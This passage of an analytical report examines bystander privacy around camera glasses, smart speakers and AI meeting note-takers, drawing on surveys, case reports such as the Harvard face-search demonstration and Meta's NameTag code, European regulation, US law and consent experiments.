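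Between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. This range covers all six scenes, although the paper's abstract applies it only to sensitive places. The low end comes from the office meeting, where 35% would accept the recording, possibly because it is hard to object in front of a manager. In the other five scenes, including the hospital and the gym, roughly 85% to 90% would act.

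Most of these actions were mild. Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% of people would avoid the camera, 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and at most 13% would complain to anyone in authority. These figures assume that people notice the recording, because the survey told them about it. If only one person in three noticed, and 90% of those acted, only 30% of the people being filmed would do anything.

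The researchers had also shown everyone photographs of where the LED was and explained what it meant. Respondents therefore knew more about the LED than most people in a gym would, but a majority of both groups still considered it inadequate.

| View of recording signals | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Current LEDs are sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| Would like sound alerts | 71.7% | 58.6% |
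| Would like more visible signals | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Would like alerts on nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| Would like the wearer to tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Wearers favored telling people in person much more than bystanders did. This is considerate if wearers do it, but it lets them choose when to, and bystanders can't know about the times they weren't told.

### Twelve ways to protect bystanders

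Wang and colleagues then invited ten researchers or designers and ten users of camera glasses to discuss, in pairs, twelve ways of protecting bystanders. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 for privacy protection, convenience, transparency and social acceptability.

| Measure | How it works | Ratings and objections |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of lights | Colours around the lens show what the camera is doing | Protection: users 5.7, researchers 3.9; tape can cover it |
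| Sound alerts | The glasses make a shutter noise or announcement | Awkward in company |
| Outward-facing display | A screen shows that the glasses are recording | Clear but ugly |
| Broadcast to phones | Nearby phones receive a notice | Protection 5.05, social acceptability 3.45 |
| Hand gestures | An open palm refuses, a thumbs-up agrees | No user chose it for public places |
| Wearable markers | Coded clothing or a beacon forbids recording | Puts the burden on the person filmed |
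| Broadcast preferences | A phone tells nearby glasses what its owner allows | Excludes people without smartphones |
| Permission requests | The glasses ask each bystander's phone | Users gave it 5.8 for protection, 2.6 for convenience |
| Face blurring | Software hides the faces of people who haven't agreed | Protection: researchers 5.6, users 5.4; drains the battery |
| Location limits | Recording switches off in places such as changing rooms | Protection: researchers 6.8, users 6.0; GPS can't tell floors apart |
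| Watermarks | Each recording carries the device's identity and the time | Requires owners to register under their real names |
| Face matching | Platforms tell registered people when they appear in uploads | Requires a database of faces |

The 20 participants, mostly young people, gave opinions about descriptions and mock-ups, so small differences mean little. But the pairs agreed that measures noticeable enough to inform people also tended to disrupt what they were doing. The pairs also disliked making potential victims responsible for protecting themselves.

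For public places, 80% of participants chose the ring of lights, though this doesn't mean they thought it was good protection. One researcher said anything more complicated would be too burdensome with so many people around, and a user who wanted to film at a tourist site said it would be impossible to ask a hundred strangers. In gyms and changing rooms, where 60% to 70% chose location limits, participants were more willing to have the glasses stop working altogether. One user questioned whether any kind of notice is enough, asking, "I know, but can I stop it?"

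### The trouble with looking ordinary

People are more willing to wear camera glasses that look like ordinary glasses, but an unusual appearance helps bystanders notice that they might be on camera. If both are true, manufacturers can make the glasses more acceptable to wearers by making them harder for bystanders to detect, and sales will be weak evidence that bystanders accept them.

Several findings support the first part of this argument. One user in the Chinese study said of the outward-facing display, "It affects appearance so much I wouldn't buy it". *Why Do You Know That About Me?* (Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht, 2026) reports a similar problem. The researchers wanted to study glasses that recognise faces in a café, but participants in earlier studies had complained that the headsets were unsuitable for everyday use, so the team switched to a pair that looked much like normal spectacles.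 Their 54 participants had consented, but a company that responds to the same complaint will also make its glasses harder for strangers to spot.

Concealment can also be part of the appeal. One wearer quoted in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* liked "how sneaky they are", because a fiancée who disliked being photographed with a phone didn't notice the glasses. The wearer found these pictures more candid. The glasses made it easy to take pictures she would probably have refused, without discussing it with her.

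The second part, that ordinary looks remove a warning, seems almost certain, but none of these studies measured the size of the effect. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* cites research in which sleek designs made it hard for bystanders to recognise that AR glasses were recording. Denning and colleagues found that a third of their café interviewees had missed a conspicuous device. A larger share would probably miss an ordinary-looking one, although people in 2026 have heard of such glasses and may be looking out for them.

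Kelly and Gilbert's result complicates the argument, because people became more accepting of a device when its label gave it a medical purpose, even though it looked the same. People might therefore accept a conspicuous device if they understood why someone was wearing it, as they do with hearing aids. This would be harder for general-purpose glasses, which can switch from translating a menu to filming a stranger.

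It is also hard to learn much from comparing Google Glass, which failed, with the Ray-Ban style glasses that now sell in the millions. The newer glasses look better, but they are also cheaper and do more, and they arrived after another decade of people filming themselves in public. A fair test would put the same camera in an ordinary frame and a conspicuous one, and measure how comfortable wearers feel, how many bystanders notice the camera, and how they react when they find out. None of the studies here did all of this.

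### Comfort, ignorance or resignation

A stranger may sit calmly next to someone in camera glasses for at least three reasons: they are comfortable with being filmed, they don't know about the camera, or they dislike it but see no point in objecting. Someone watching from across the room couldn't tell which reason applies.

Researchers could distinguish ignorance, resignation and comfort in two steps. They could first tell people about the camera, and those who had not known about it would react. They could then offer everyone an easy way to refuse, which people who had been resigned would take and people who were comfortable would not.

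Denning and colleagues came closest to doing this. They asked people whether they had noticed the glasses, told them what the glasses could do, and then asked whether they would want to give permission before someone recorded them. Seventeen said yes. Only 12 people had reacted negatively, so at least five who wanted to be asked had not, which means some of the apparent indifference was not consent. A few people said they felt helpless to get what they wanted, and 12 were interested in a device that would block recording, though this might depend on the cost and effort.

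The Chinese survey can't show who is unaware of the recording, because respondents were all told about it. It does suggest that people who know about the recording are mostly uncomfortable with it. Wang and colleagues mention "privacy resignation" as one reason why bystanders' demands did not change with familiarity, but they didn't ask a question that tested for it. The 35% who would accept recording in a meeting could be comfortable, resigned or afraid of their boss.

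A deliberative poll, in which people learn about and discuss a subject before giving their views, can at least make respondents better informed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes such polls with 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. The lab ran them with Meta, which has an interest in what people come to accept. Participants also considered rules for these products in general, which is easier than confronting a particular stranger about them.

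Trials with working devices are more realistic but have a similar problem. Regenbrecht and colleagues argue that photographs, surveys and dummy devices demand too much imagination, so they had 27 people wear working AR glasses in a university atrium while 27 others went without. Signs told everyone in the building that an experiment was taking place. Giving notice was right, but it means the study can't show what people accept when nobody tells them.

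Some people may be quietly becoming more guarded around camera glasses. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), an American survey by the review site Security.org, found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as the general population to say the glasses had led them to change their behaviour in public. In the same survey, 78% of women and 65% of men were worried about secret recording, a difference that a combined average would hide. Security.org is a commercial site, so these figures deserve some caution.

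### Whether people will get used to it

Many people expect the objections to fade. New eyewear has looked odd before. Kelly recalls that twentieth-century critics praised the pince-nez for being almost invisible, then mocked tortoiseshell spectacles as heavy and obtrusive. People also once worried about phone cameras and now hardly notice them. A scientist in one of the Seattle cafés said of camera glasses that "if it gets popular people would be clued in".

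*Meta Ray Ban Smart Glasses* compares two national surveys in Norway, one of 1,290 people in 2020 and one of 1,086 people in 2026. The surveys tracked general attitudes to AI, but not how attitudes to smart glasses changed. Attitudes to AI became more positive over those six years, especially among the young, while chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Most respondents still had concerns about AI's effects on society, such as the misuse of data by companies.

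The researchers also looked at who would use technology that warned them of smart glasses recording nearby. Worries about corporate data abuse and about fake news and propaganda predicted willingness to use it, as did age and other personal characteristics, general attitudes to AI, and traits associated with adopting technology early. So people can like AI more than they used to and still want protection from other people's glasses. Norway's government is planning stricter rules for smart glasses, according to OECD's *Norway Plans Stricter Regulation of AI-Enabled Smart Glasses to Protect Privacy* (2026).

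In the Chinese survey, wearers who were more familiar with smart glasses worried less about privacy, but bystanders were very worried however familiar they were. If familiarity reduces wearers' worry, then as the glasses spread, wearers will feel more at ease while the people around them will not. But Wang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, and people who never worried much about privacy may have been more likely to take an interest in the glasses. Following the same people for several years would help show which explanation is right.

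Confidence in the LED was highest among people who described themselves as very familiar with the glasses, but lower among those who had used them. Wang and colleagues suggest that users discover how little the light does in practice. The result for users comes from only about 67 current or former users, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if experience reassured people.

Phone cameras are also a less encouraging precedent than they seem. People got used to them partly because they can see a raised phone and turn away, smile or object. In South Korea, a technical standard also calls for phone cameras to make a shutter sound. Wearers can operate camera glasses with only a touch or a spoken command, so people can't adapt to them in the same way. *Black Mirror?* (2026), a study of how the public makes sense of AI devices that record daily life, concludes from earlier research that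 people remain unsure what smart glasses can do even as the glasses become more discreet and more normal.

People might adapt by assuming that any pair of glasses could be recording. Being recorded would then no longer surprise them, and in this sense the scientist in Seattle would be right. But they would lose the freedom to ignore strangers, and would start to suspect the many people who wear ordinary glasses. A philosophy student in the same study thought society would eventually stop caring about embarrassing recordings, but admitted that in the meantime people lose their jobs over Facebook posts.

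In the American survey, 85% of adults wanted a law requiring smart glasses to show when they are recording. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports that some schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban the glasses. DEF CON, a hacker conference, reportedly banned them without exception in 2026 and told people whose smart glasses had prescription lenses to bring another pair. Staff can enforce such a ban only if they can tell which glasses contain a camera.

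## Case reports of camera glasses in public

People can't report a recording in a survey if they never noticed it. Case reports draw on other evidence, such as videos that wearers post, code inside an app, and accounts from witnesses who happened to notice. They can show how something happened but not how often, because they only cover cases that somebody noticed or chose to publish.

In August 2026, witnesses at a children's spray pool on Boston Common told police that a man had been filming children with a phone and a pair of camera sunglasses. According to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026), people at the pool confronted the man, who tried to break the glasses. The man has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided the case. The incident would not have been reported if everyone had politely ignored a man in sunglasses. Journalists also look harder for such stories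 now that the glasses sell in the millions, so reports may rise faster than incidents.

### Greeting a stranger by name

In 2024, Harvard students Caine Ardayfio and AnhPhu Nguyen linked Meta's glasses to a face search engine and posted a video of themselves using the system. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) describes a scene at the subway station near Harvard. Ardayfio approaches a woman he has never met, greets her by name, holds out a hand and says he thinks they met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. "Oh, yeah," she replies with a smile, getting up from her seat.

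The trick relied on a different courtesy at each step.

| What the student did | The norm it relied on | What the woman could normally assume |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at her through ordinary-looking glasses | Don't scrutinise strangers who look normal | A glance is not a search, and she would notice a camera |
| Greeted her by name | Return the greeting of someone who knows you | Strangers don't know her name |
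| Mentioned a group she had a link to | Presume honesty | Only someone from that group would know about the link |
| Held out a hand and asked her to confirm | Don't embarrass someone who is being friendly | He would be embarrassed too if he were wrong |

If she had answered "no", she would have been telling a friendly man that he was mistaken, when she might have forgotten him. Agreeing seemed harmless. We can't tell from the video whether she was giving him what Goffman called working acceptance or really thought she remembered him.

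The students chose Meta's glasses because they "look almost indistinguishable from regular glasses", according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*. Core77 describes them approaching two strangers on public transport, pretending to recognise one and to know the other. Since the students picked the scenes, the video can't show how often the software named the wrong person or how many strangers said they had never met the students. But a single success shows that the method can work on someone who suspects nothing.

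Ardayfio and Nguyen call the project an awareness campaign. They did not release the code, and they published a guide to removing one's details from the search services. Ardayfio argues that the possible abusers are several orders of magnitude fewer than the people who now know about the danger. But the video had more than 20 million views, and three orders of magnitude fewer would still be 20,000 people. The students' stronger argument is that almost nobody they spoke to had known such searches were possible. The programming took them only four days, so others could presumably have done the same without announcing it.

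In this case the wearers exploited the norm, using software they had written. They gained a huge audience from the politeness of a woman they had just looked up. The face search company shares the responsibility because it lets people search for the face of someone they have no connection with. Meta supplied the camera, which looked like a pair of glasses, but not the face search.

### Filming women for an audience

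Some men use camera glasses to collect phone numbers and followers. The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) describes its researchers' analysis of 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026, linked to communities of "pick-up artists", men who trade techniques for approaching women. Men in camera glasses ask women for a phone number or an Instagram handle and then post the footage, which the researchers call "ambient capture". Some of the women were at work, at the gym, or on the beach in swimwear.

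The researchers classified about 60% of the interactions in a subset of covertly filmed videos as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away, and men often persisted after the women showed discomfort or refused. In about 43% of the videos analysed, the women faced abusive comments online, some of which revealed personal details.

These findings are early, and the university's announcement gives neither the size of the subset nor the definition of potential harassment. The percentages come from videos by a community that rewards bold approaches, so they don't show how everyone who buys the glasses behaves. They may not even represent pick-up artists well, because a man might not post a video if the woman walked off at once and the footage was dull, or if he badly frightened someone and the footage was evidence of it.

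The encounters the study describes depend on politeness, though the study didn't measure it. Milica Stilinovic, one of the researchers, says the men can seem disarming. She also says the online influencer Andrew Tate advises asking for a social media handle because it appears less pushy than asking for a phone number. In Brown and Levinson's terms, asking for a handle looks like a smaller imposition. Once the footage is online, commenters may use it to work out a woman's name and location.

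A woman who smiles until she can leave is usually trying to end the conversation without causing a scene, especially if she is at work and the man is a customer. She assumes the smile will be forgotten, but on video it can look like interest, and it prolongs the clip. The researchers say such footage rarely triggers a platform's rules because it looks like ordinary social interaction. The encounter's normal appearance can therefore mislead moderators as well as the woman.

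The wearer is the one exploiting the norm here. He conceals the camera, gains an audience and leaves the woman with the consequences. But Meta sells most of the glasses and owns Instagram, so it profits from both and could act on both.

### Dormant face recognition in Meta's app

In early June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put face-recognition code for its glasses into their companion phone app, Meta AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, then examined the app and confirmed that the code was there. Meta called the feature NameTag internally, and some core components had been in the app since January, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). The feature was not available to users, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

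The code was designed to turn each face into a *faceprint*, a list of 2,048 numbers describing its features. Two pictures of the same face should produce similar lists, so software can recognise a person by finding a close match. EFF explains that, with the feature on, the system would convert every new face in view into a faceprint and compare it with those in the user's own database. Another researcher manually added a face using developer tools, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view.

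On that description, the system was more limited than the Harvard students' because it could recognise only people whose faceprints were already stored and could not look up strangers on the internet. A database of friends who had agreed to be in it might simply help someone who is bad at names. But to find those friends, the software would have to measure every face in view, including the faces of people it failed to recognise.

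EFF reported in a follow-up that Meta removed nearly all traces of NameTag in an update on 5 June, less than 48 hours after the story broke. The company would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return or what had happened to any data from internal tests. In September, Hamburg's data protection authority published a technical report on the glasses. The authority found face-related database tables in the app, all of them empty, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* (Rijo, 2026).

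Code of this kind shows what a company has built, but not what it has decided to do with it, and firms often develop features they never release. Nobody has shown that NameTag identified a member of the public, so the case does not yet meet the test for exploitation, which requires an actual gain and loss. But Meta could have switched the feature on without changing anything a bystander can see, so bystanders could not have told whether a wearer was just glancing at them or wearing glasses that recognised them.

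### Lights that people miss, cover or remove

Meta designed its glasses to stop recording if someone covers the recording light. But SmarterArticles recounts that in October 2025 reporters found a hobbyist who charged $60 to alter the hardware so that the camera worked with the light off. Next Reality's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that sellers had advertised such services on Meta's own marketplace.

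Meta responded in July 2026 with an update that disables the camera if someone destroys or removes the light, and said it was taking down the listings. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the update is for the second-generation glasses. It should stop the simplest alterations, but people who sell workarounds have a reason to look for new ones.

Anyone who pays to have the recording light removed from Meta's camera glasses intends to deceive. The wearer and the seller are then to blame, and Meta is responsible only for how easy it made the alteration and how quickly it reacted. In September 2026, Paris prosecutors announced that they had opened several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent. Meta responded that it had taken several steps against tampering.

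But tampering may be only a small part of the problem. HateAid, a German campaign group, found that 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a sign of recording, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train*). Even if everyone saw the light, only about four adults in ten would know it meant recording. HateAid has filed a criminal complaint over the glasses, so it is not a neutral source, but the Hamburg regulator reached a similar conclusion. According to PPC Land, the regulator's report found that the light's visibility depends heavily on distance and angle, and that the light does not reliably inform people.

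The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, had already warned in 2019 that lights and sounds work poorly as signals in crowded places. A company that keeps relying on a signal after repeated findings that bystanders miss it is much like the robot operator who notices that people jump aside and keeps the setting. Wearers who do not tamper with the light may sincerely believe they have given fair warning.

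Continuous recording would make the light even less useful, because a light that was always on would show only that someone was wearing the glasses. Swierczynski writes in *Meta glasses’ privacy protections neglect those being watched* that Meta is developing a prototype that captures the wearer's surroundings all day.

### Who else sees the recordings

People other than the wearer may see footage from camera glasses, though bystanders who notice the camera will usually assume the wearer is the only viewer. Swedish news outlets reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses. Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* says the workers were labelling material to train AI, and that the recordings reportedly included bathroom visits, bank details and intimate moments. Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*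 says members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to clarify what had happened.

These are still only press reports, but they resemble the earlier case of the test Roombas, whose pictures also reached contractors. If they are accurate, it was the company that did the exploiting. Someone who undresses in front of a partner wearing camera glasses assumes that only the partner can see. The partner may assume the same, and may therefore be as much a victim as the person in the picture.

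### Regulators, courts and house rules in Europe

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the question of blame in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026). The statement interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A wearer who sends a video only to a friend or relative is exempt, because the law doesn't apply to purely personal activities. The exemption ends when the wearer posts the video on a public account. A European pick-up artist with an Instagram channel would therefore have to comply with the whole GDPR, including its duty to inform the people he films.

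The wearer's exemption doesn't cover companies. If a wearer asks the glasses what is in front of them and the AI analyses an image that includes other people, the provider can be legally responsible for handling those people's data. Such providers "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform bystanders. According to SmarterArticles, the board also rules out getting consent after the recording, so a wearer can't obtain it by asking "Is it OK if I post this?" at the end of a conversation.

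The board wants indicators that people can see in most kinds of light, and suggests shutter sounds, spoken commands, optional phone alerts and frames that are easier to recognise. According to Swierczynski, Meta has called an audible shutter "simply not practical", although phone cameras in South Korea already have one. The board's statement is preliminary and binds no particular company. It also leaves a gap for footage shared in private chats, where the people secretly filmed are just as unaware of it as those who end up on Instagram. Criminal law may cover some of those recordings.

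National bodies and private groups have gone further. The table draws on Soares.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Hamburg's parliament | Called for a ban on public transport and in swimming pools |
| October | Hans Anders, a chain of opticians | Stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in Dutch and Belgian shops |
| 19 November | Dutch Data Protection Authority | Advised people not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and urged venues to ban them |
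| 24 November | Federation of German Consumer Organisations | Sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that use in public can break privacy law |
| 26 November | Dutch consumer and online safety groups | Asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, with a ruling expected by 24 December |

Venue bans on camera glasses may help even though staff will miss many pairs. Asking a wearer to stop can feel like what Swierczynski calls a "social faux pas", because it means accusing someone who may have done nothing. A sign on the door removes some of that awkwardness because a customer can point to the rule instead of making a personal accusation. A wearer who breaks the rule also can't claim not to have known about it.

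Other changes under discussion would favour the companies. EU governments back a revision of the GDPR that would recognise AI training as a possible "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Soares explains that under their version, people could object to the use of their data, but a company could sometimes continue using it. Supporters say the revision simplifies the rules. Even an absolute right to object would do little for people who don't know the video exists.

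### Google's rules for its own glasses

Google published its privacy rules on 12 November 2026, four weeks before the planned launch of its glasses. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that covering the recording light blocks the camera. Google's announcement, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026), also promises encryption and face redaction.

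The redaction applies when the wearer uses the AI, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. It would address the European board's concern about images that assistants analyse, and should make it harder for the assistant to identify a stranger. It would not stop a pick-up artist from recording an ordinary video. To prevent that, Google relies on wearers to act responsibly. On a setup screen shown in GadgetBond's *Google details privacy safeguards for its AI smart glasses* (2026), Google tells buyers not to record without permission, film in sensitive places, or cover or damage the light.

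Low (2026), in *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy*, finds the announcement a little attention-seeking but considers some of the policies good. That seems fair. Hiding faces from the assistant protects even people who never see the indicator light. The setup screen is weaker because the people it is meant to restrain are the most likely to ignore it. KSL asks what people should do once they know someone is recording, and the light doesn't help with that.

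### Whether American law is enough

American recording laws are poorly suited to these cases. Where the law requires only one participant's consent, a man who films himself chatting to a woman can give that consent himself. Laws about recording conversations often don't cover silent video taken on a public street.

Legislators in California and Louisiana introduced bills on wearable devices in 2026. California's SB 1130, as it stood in April, would make it a crime to use a wearable to record someone without explicit consent in a place of business where people can reasonably expect privacy, and would ban disabling the recording light (LexisNexis, 2026). This might protect a woman in a changing room but not one walking down the street. EFF wants stronger privacy laws that let individuals sue companies. There is a precedent in face recognition, where Meta paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit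 over its earlier use of the technology on photographs.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks new rules aimed at the glasses are premature. Its paper *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that cameras and smartphones caused similar alarm when they were new, that all 50 states already have laws on recording conversations, and that someone with bad intentions could livestream from a phone with no warning light. New York's courts, for example, bar visitors from wearing smart glasses in courtrooms, but they also ban filming there with phones. Ambrose would punish misuse rather than restrict a useful product, and proposes banning accessories that defeat the recording light, just as many states ban number-plate covers that drivers use to dodge tolls.

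The proposal on accessories is sensible, and rules that cover every hidden camera would last longer than rules about one kind of eyewear. But somebody would have to extend the old prohibitions to the new accessories, which is part of the case for new law. Ambrose also calls for comprehensive federal privacy legislation, which the United States doesn't have. The phone comparison doesn't account for the reason the Harvard students chose glasses. Punishing misuse afterwards depends on victims finding out about it, and the women in the Sydney videos might find out only if someone recognised them online.

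### Wearers who need the camera

Camera glasses can help some people with impaired sight or hearing. Ambrose points out that blind and low-vision people can ask the glasses to identify an object or warn them of a hazard. CNIL (2026), the French privacy regulator, adds that glasses can help people who have lost peripheral vision by enhancing their remaining sight. In *Smart glasses*, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, also mentions greater independence for people with impaired hearing.

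These uses seldom require the features bystanders object to most. A blind person checking whether a chair is free needs a description at that moment, not a stored video of whoever is sitting next to it. Makers could offer a mode that describes the scene without saving anything, although images might still pass through a company's servers. Face recognition is harder to separate from the benefit. Sighted people see at a glance which friend has walked in, and a blind wearer may reasonably want the same. Ardayfio suggests a similar aid for people with Alzheimer's who no longer recognise their relatives. Limiting recognition to people who have agreed to it would serve both groups, but the glasses would still briefly measure everyone else's face.

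The European board notes that people with visual impairments may not be able to see the light on camera glasses. A shutter sound would alert them to a nearby camera, but they still wouldn't know who was wearing it.

A ban on camera glasses at the door most harms customers who rely on them to read the menu. The venue can make an exception, but the customer then has to explain a disability to a stranger. Staff who are too polite to question the explanation will also admit anyone who lies about needing the glasses.

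## Interviews, experiments and lawsuits on devices that listen to conversation

People who notice a camera can turn away from it, but to avoid a microphone they have to stop talking, leave or ask its owner to switch it off. All of these interrupt the conversation, so objecting to a listening device is awkward even when everyone can see it.

A guest who notices a smart speaker in a friend's kitchen may want it unplugged but not ask. The request would imply that the friend would let a company eavesdrop on visitors, or that the guest has something to hide. In Brown and Levinson's terms, it threatens both people's face, or public self-image. Asking is embarrassing right away, while any harm from a recording is uncertain and may never be discovered. If the guest stays silent, the friend may conclude that the guest doesn't mind.

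Silence is even harder to interpret in a group. Suppose a colleague brings an AI note-taker to a meeting with eight other people. All eight would rather not be transcribed, but each has only a 5% chance of saying so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks up is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In practice, each person may also take the others' silence as a sign that they don't mind, which makes an objection even less likely. The colleague would hear the same silence if all eight were happy to be transcribed.

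### Guests and other people's speakers

In 2019, Google's hardware chief, Rick Osterloh, said he told visitors about the devices in his home. He added that "it's probably something that the products themselves should try to indicate", according to HotHardware's *Google Hardware Chief Discusses Smart Speaker Etiquette For House Guests*. A host who mentions the speaker makes it easier for a guest to raise the subject, but a guest who objects to it still has to tell the host in person.

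Thakkar, He and colleagues (2022), in *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas*, studied how people would like to learn what the devices in a smart home are collecting. They surveyed 136 users and 123 bystanders about four kinds of notice. Thakkar, Huang and Yao (2022), in *Informing the Design of Privacy Awareness Mechanisms in Smart Homes*, summarise the answers:

| Notice | What people liked | What people disliked |
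|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Detailed information | No control; bystanders thought it violated social norms |
| Phone app | Detailed, and available on one's own device | Users worried about security, bystanders about the user's privacy |
| Coloured light | Unobtrusive and easy to understand | Little information; a psychological burden for bystanders |
| Spoken warning | Effortless; bystanders thought it reduced confrontations | Little information; annoying and intimidating |

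The dashboard gives a guest the most information but may be embarrassing to use, presumably because the guest would have to ask for it or check it in front of the host. In a demonstration of the spoken warning, a speaker announced that a television was collecting a large amount of data. An announcement like this saves the guest from raising the subject, but it makes the visit somewhat less relaxed.

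Bystanders also tended to consider their relationship with the owner and who had power over whom, while users prioritized what the device could do. A cleaner, for example, may find it harder to object than the owner's sister. Thakkar and colleagues recommend giving people choices as well as notices, since none of the four notices alone lets a guest refuse.

*I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021) studies conflicts between device owners and the people who encounter their devices. A focus group participant drew a possible solution, with a red switch at the front door that turns off every connected device in the house and an owner in a tin foil hat announcing where the devices are. The hat may have been a joke, but people who worry about listening devices risk looking paranoid. As the title suggests, a guest who objects also has to give reasons, and the owner decides whether they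 are good enough.

### Handing over a phone

Awkwardness can also lead people to accept much greater intrusions than a smart speaker in a kitchen. American police may search someone without a warrant if that person consents voluntarily, so judges must often decide whether someone felt free to refuse. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) tested whether outsiders can judge how free a person felt to refuse.

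Their first experiment involved 203 undergraduates. An experimenter, who was also an undergraduate and wore ordinary clothes, asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter would take each phone out of the room "to check for some things". The other 100 only read about this request, then predicted what they would do and what a reasonable person would do.

Of the 103 students who faced the request, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitation. Only two expressed unease or objected. Most of the students in the experiment used their phones for banking, and half kept information such as passwords on them. Among those who only imagined the request, 14.1% thought a reasonable person would comply.

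In a second experiment with 200 students, the experimenter told half of them that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| Experiment | Students who handed over their phone | Students who predicted they would |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.1% | 27.6% |
| Second, without a statement of the right to refuse | 90.4% | 12.2% |
| Second, with the statement | 83.0% | 30.4% |

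The statement did not significantly reduce compliance. But each group had only about 50 people, too few to reliably detect a drop of even 20 percentage points. Most students who heard the statement understood that they could refuse without penalty, but those who faced the request didn't feel significantly freer to say no. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure to comply is social, so information alone does little to relieve it. If this also applies to listening devices, people may learn from a light or a chime that they are being recorded without finding it any easier to object.

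Like participants in many of the robot experiments, the students had come to take part in research and could reasonably trust the experimenter. Sommers and Bohns therefore also used police records. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 motorists to consent to a search, and all but three agreed. Offered a dollar for a nearly exact answer, 99 people online guessed on average that 65% had agreed. Motorists may have complied because they feared the police, so their compliance is weak evidence about politeness. But the low guesses suggest that people underestimate compliance outside the laboratory too.

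This is a reason to be careful with surveys about recording. In the Chinese survey of camera glasses, many bystanders said they would ask the wearer to stop, but far fewer would do so if they overestimated their firmness as badly as these students did. The students also had to do something to comply, whereas people at a meeting with a note-taker only have to carry on talking.

### Note-takers in meetings

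Otter.ai, an American company, sells an assistant that joins online meetings as a visible participant and transcribes them. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), once a user grants it access, it can join every meeting in their calendar, even those they have declined. It then emails notes to the other attendees and prompts them to grant access as well. Because the assistant can attend without the user, colleagues who dislike it may be unable to raise this with the user during the meeting.

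Four lawsuits filed against Otter in August and September 2025 now form one case. The plaintiffs allege that Otter transcribed private conversations without everyone's consent and used them to train its AI without adequately disclosing it. Otter replied that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and privacy claims proceed, as MLex reports in *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

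The judge found it plausible, on the plaintiffs' account, that Otter kept and used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper and not just the host's tool, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). But the judge dismissed claims of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The ruling doesn't establish that any of the allegations are true.

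The dispute over whose tool Otter is also bears on what people expect in meetings. They expect colleagues to take notes, and software that only takes notes for a colleague comes close to that. If the plaintiffs are right, the company behind Otter also used what people said for its own purposes. That would be a norm gap, and a participant could miss it even with the note-taker's name on the screen.

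Granola, which faces a similar lawsuit filed in July 2026, doesn't add a visible participant to the call. It takes the sound from the user's computer and produces a live transcript, though it says it doesn't save the audio. The plaintiffs quote a line from its website, "Other people in the room won't know it's there". Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark as notices, but both are off unless the user turns them on. On some plans, it also uses anonymised meeting data by default to improve its models. Participants without an account can't opt out, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) point out in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*.

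Users may like an invisible note-taker partly because having to explain a visible one embarrasses them too. Granola avoids this by leaving the other participants uninformed, so their silence is not evidence that they accept the transcription, even reluctantly.

Courts may nevertheless infer consent from what people do. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 case in which a California appeals court held that a plaintiff had implicitly consented to call recording. Sommers and Bohns's results suggest caution about such inferences, because almost everyone goes along with a request, including people who don't feel free to refuse.

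### Whether people would object if it were easy

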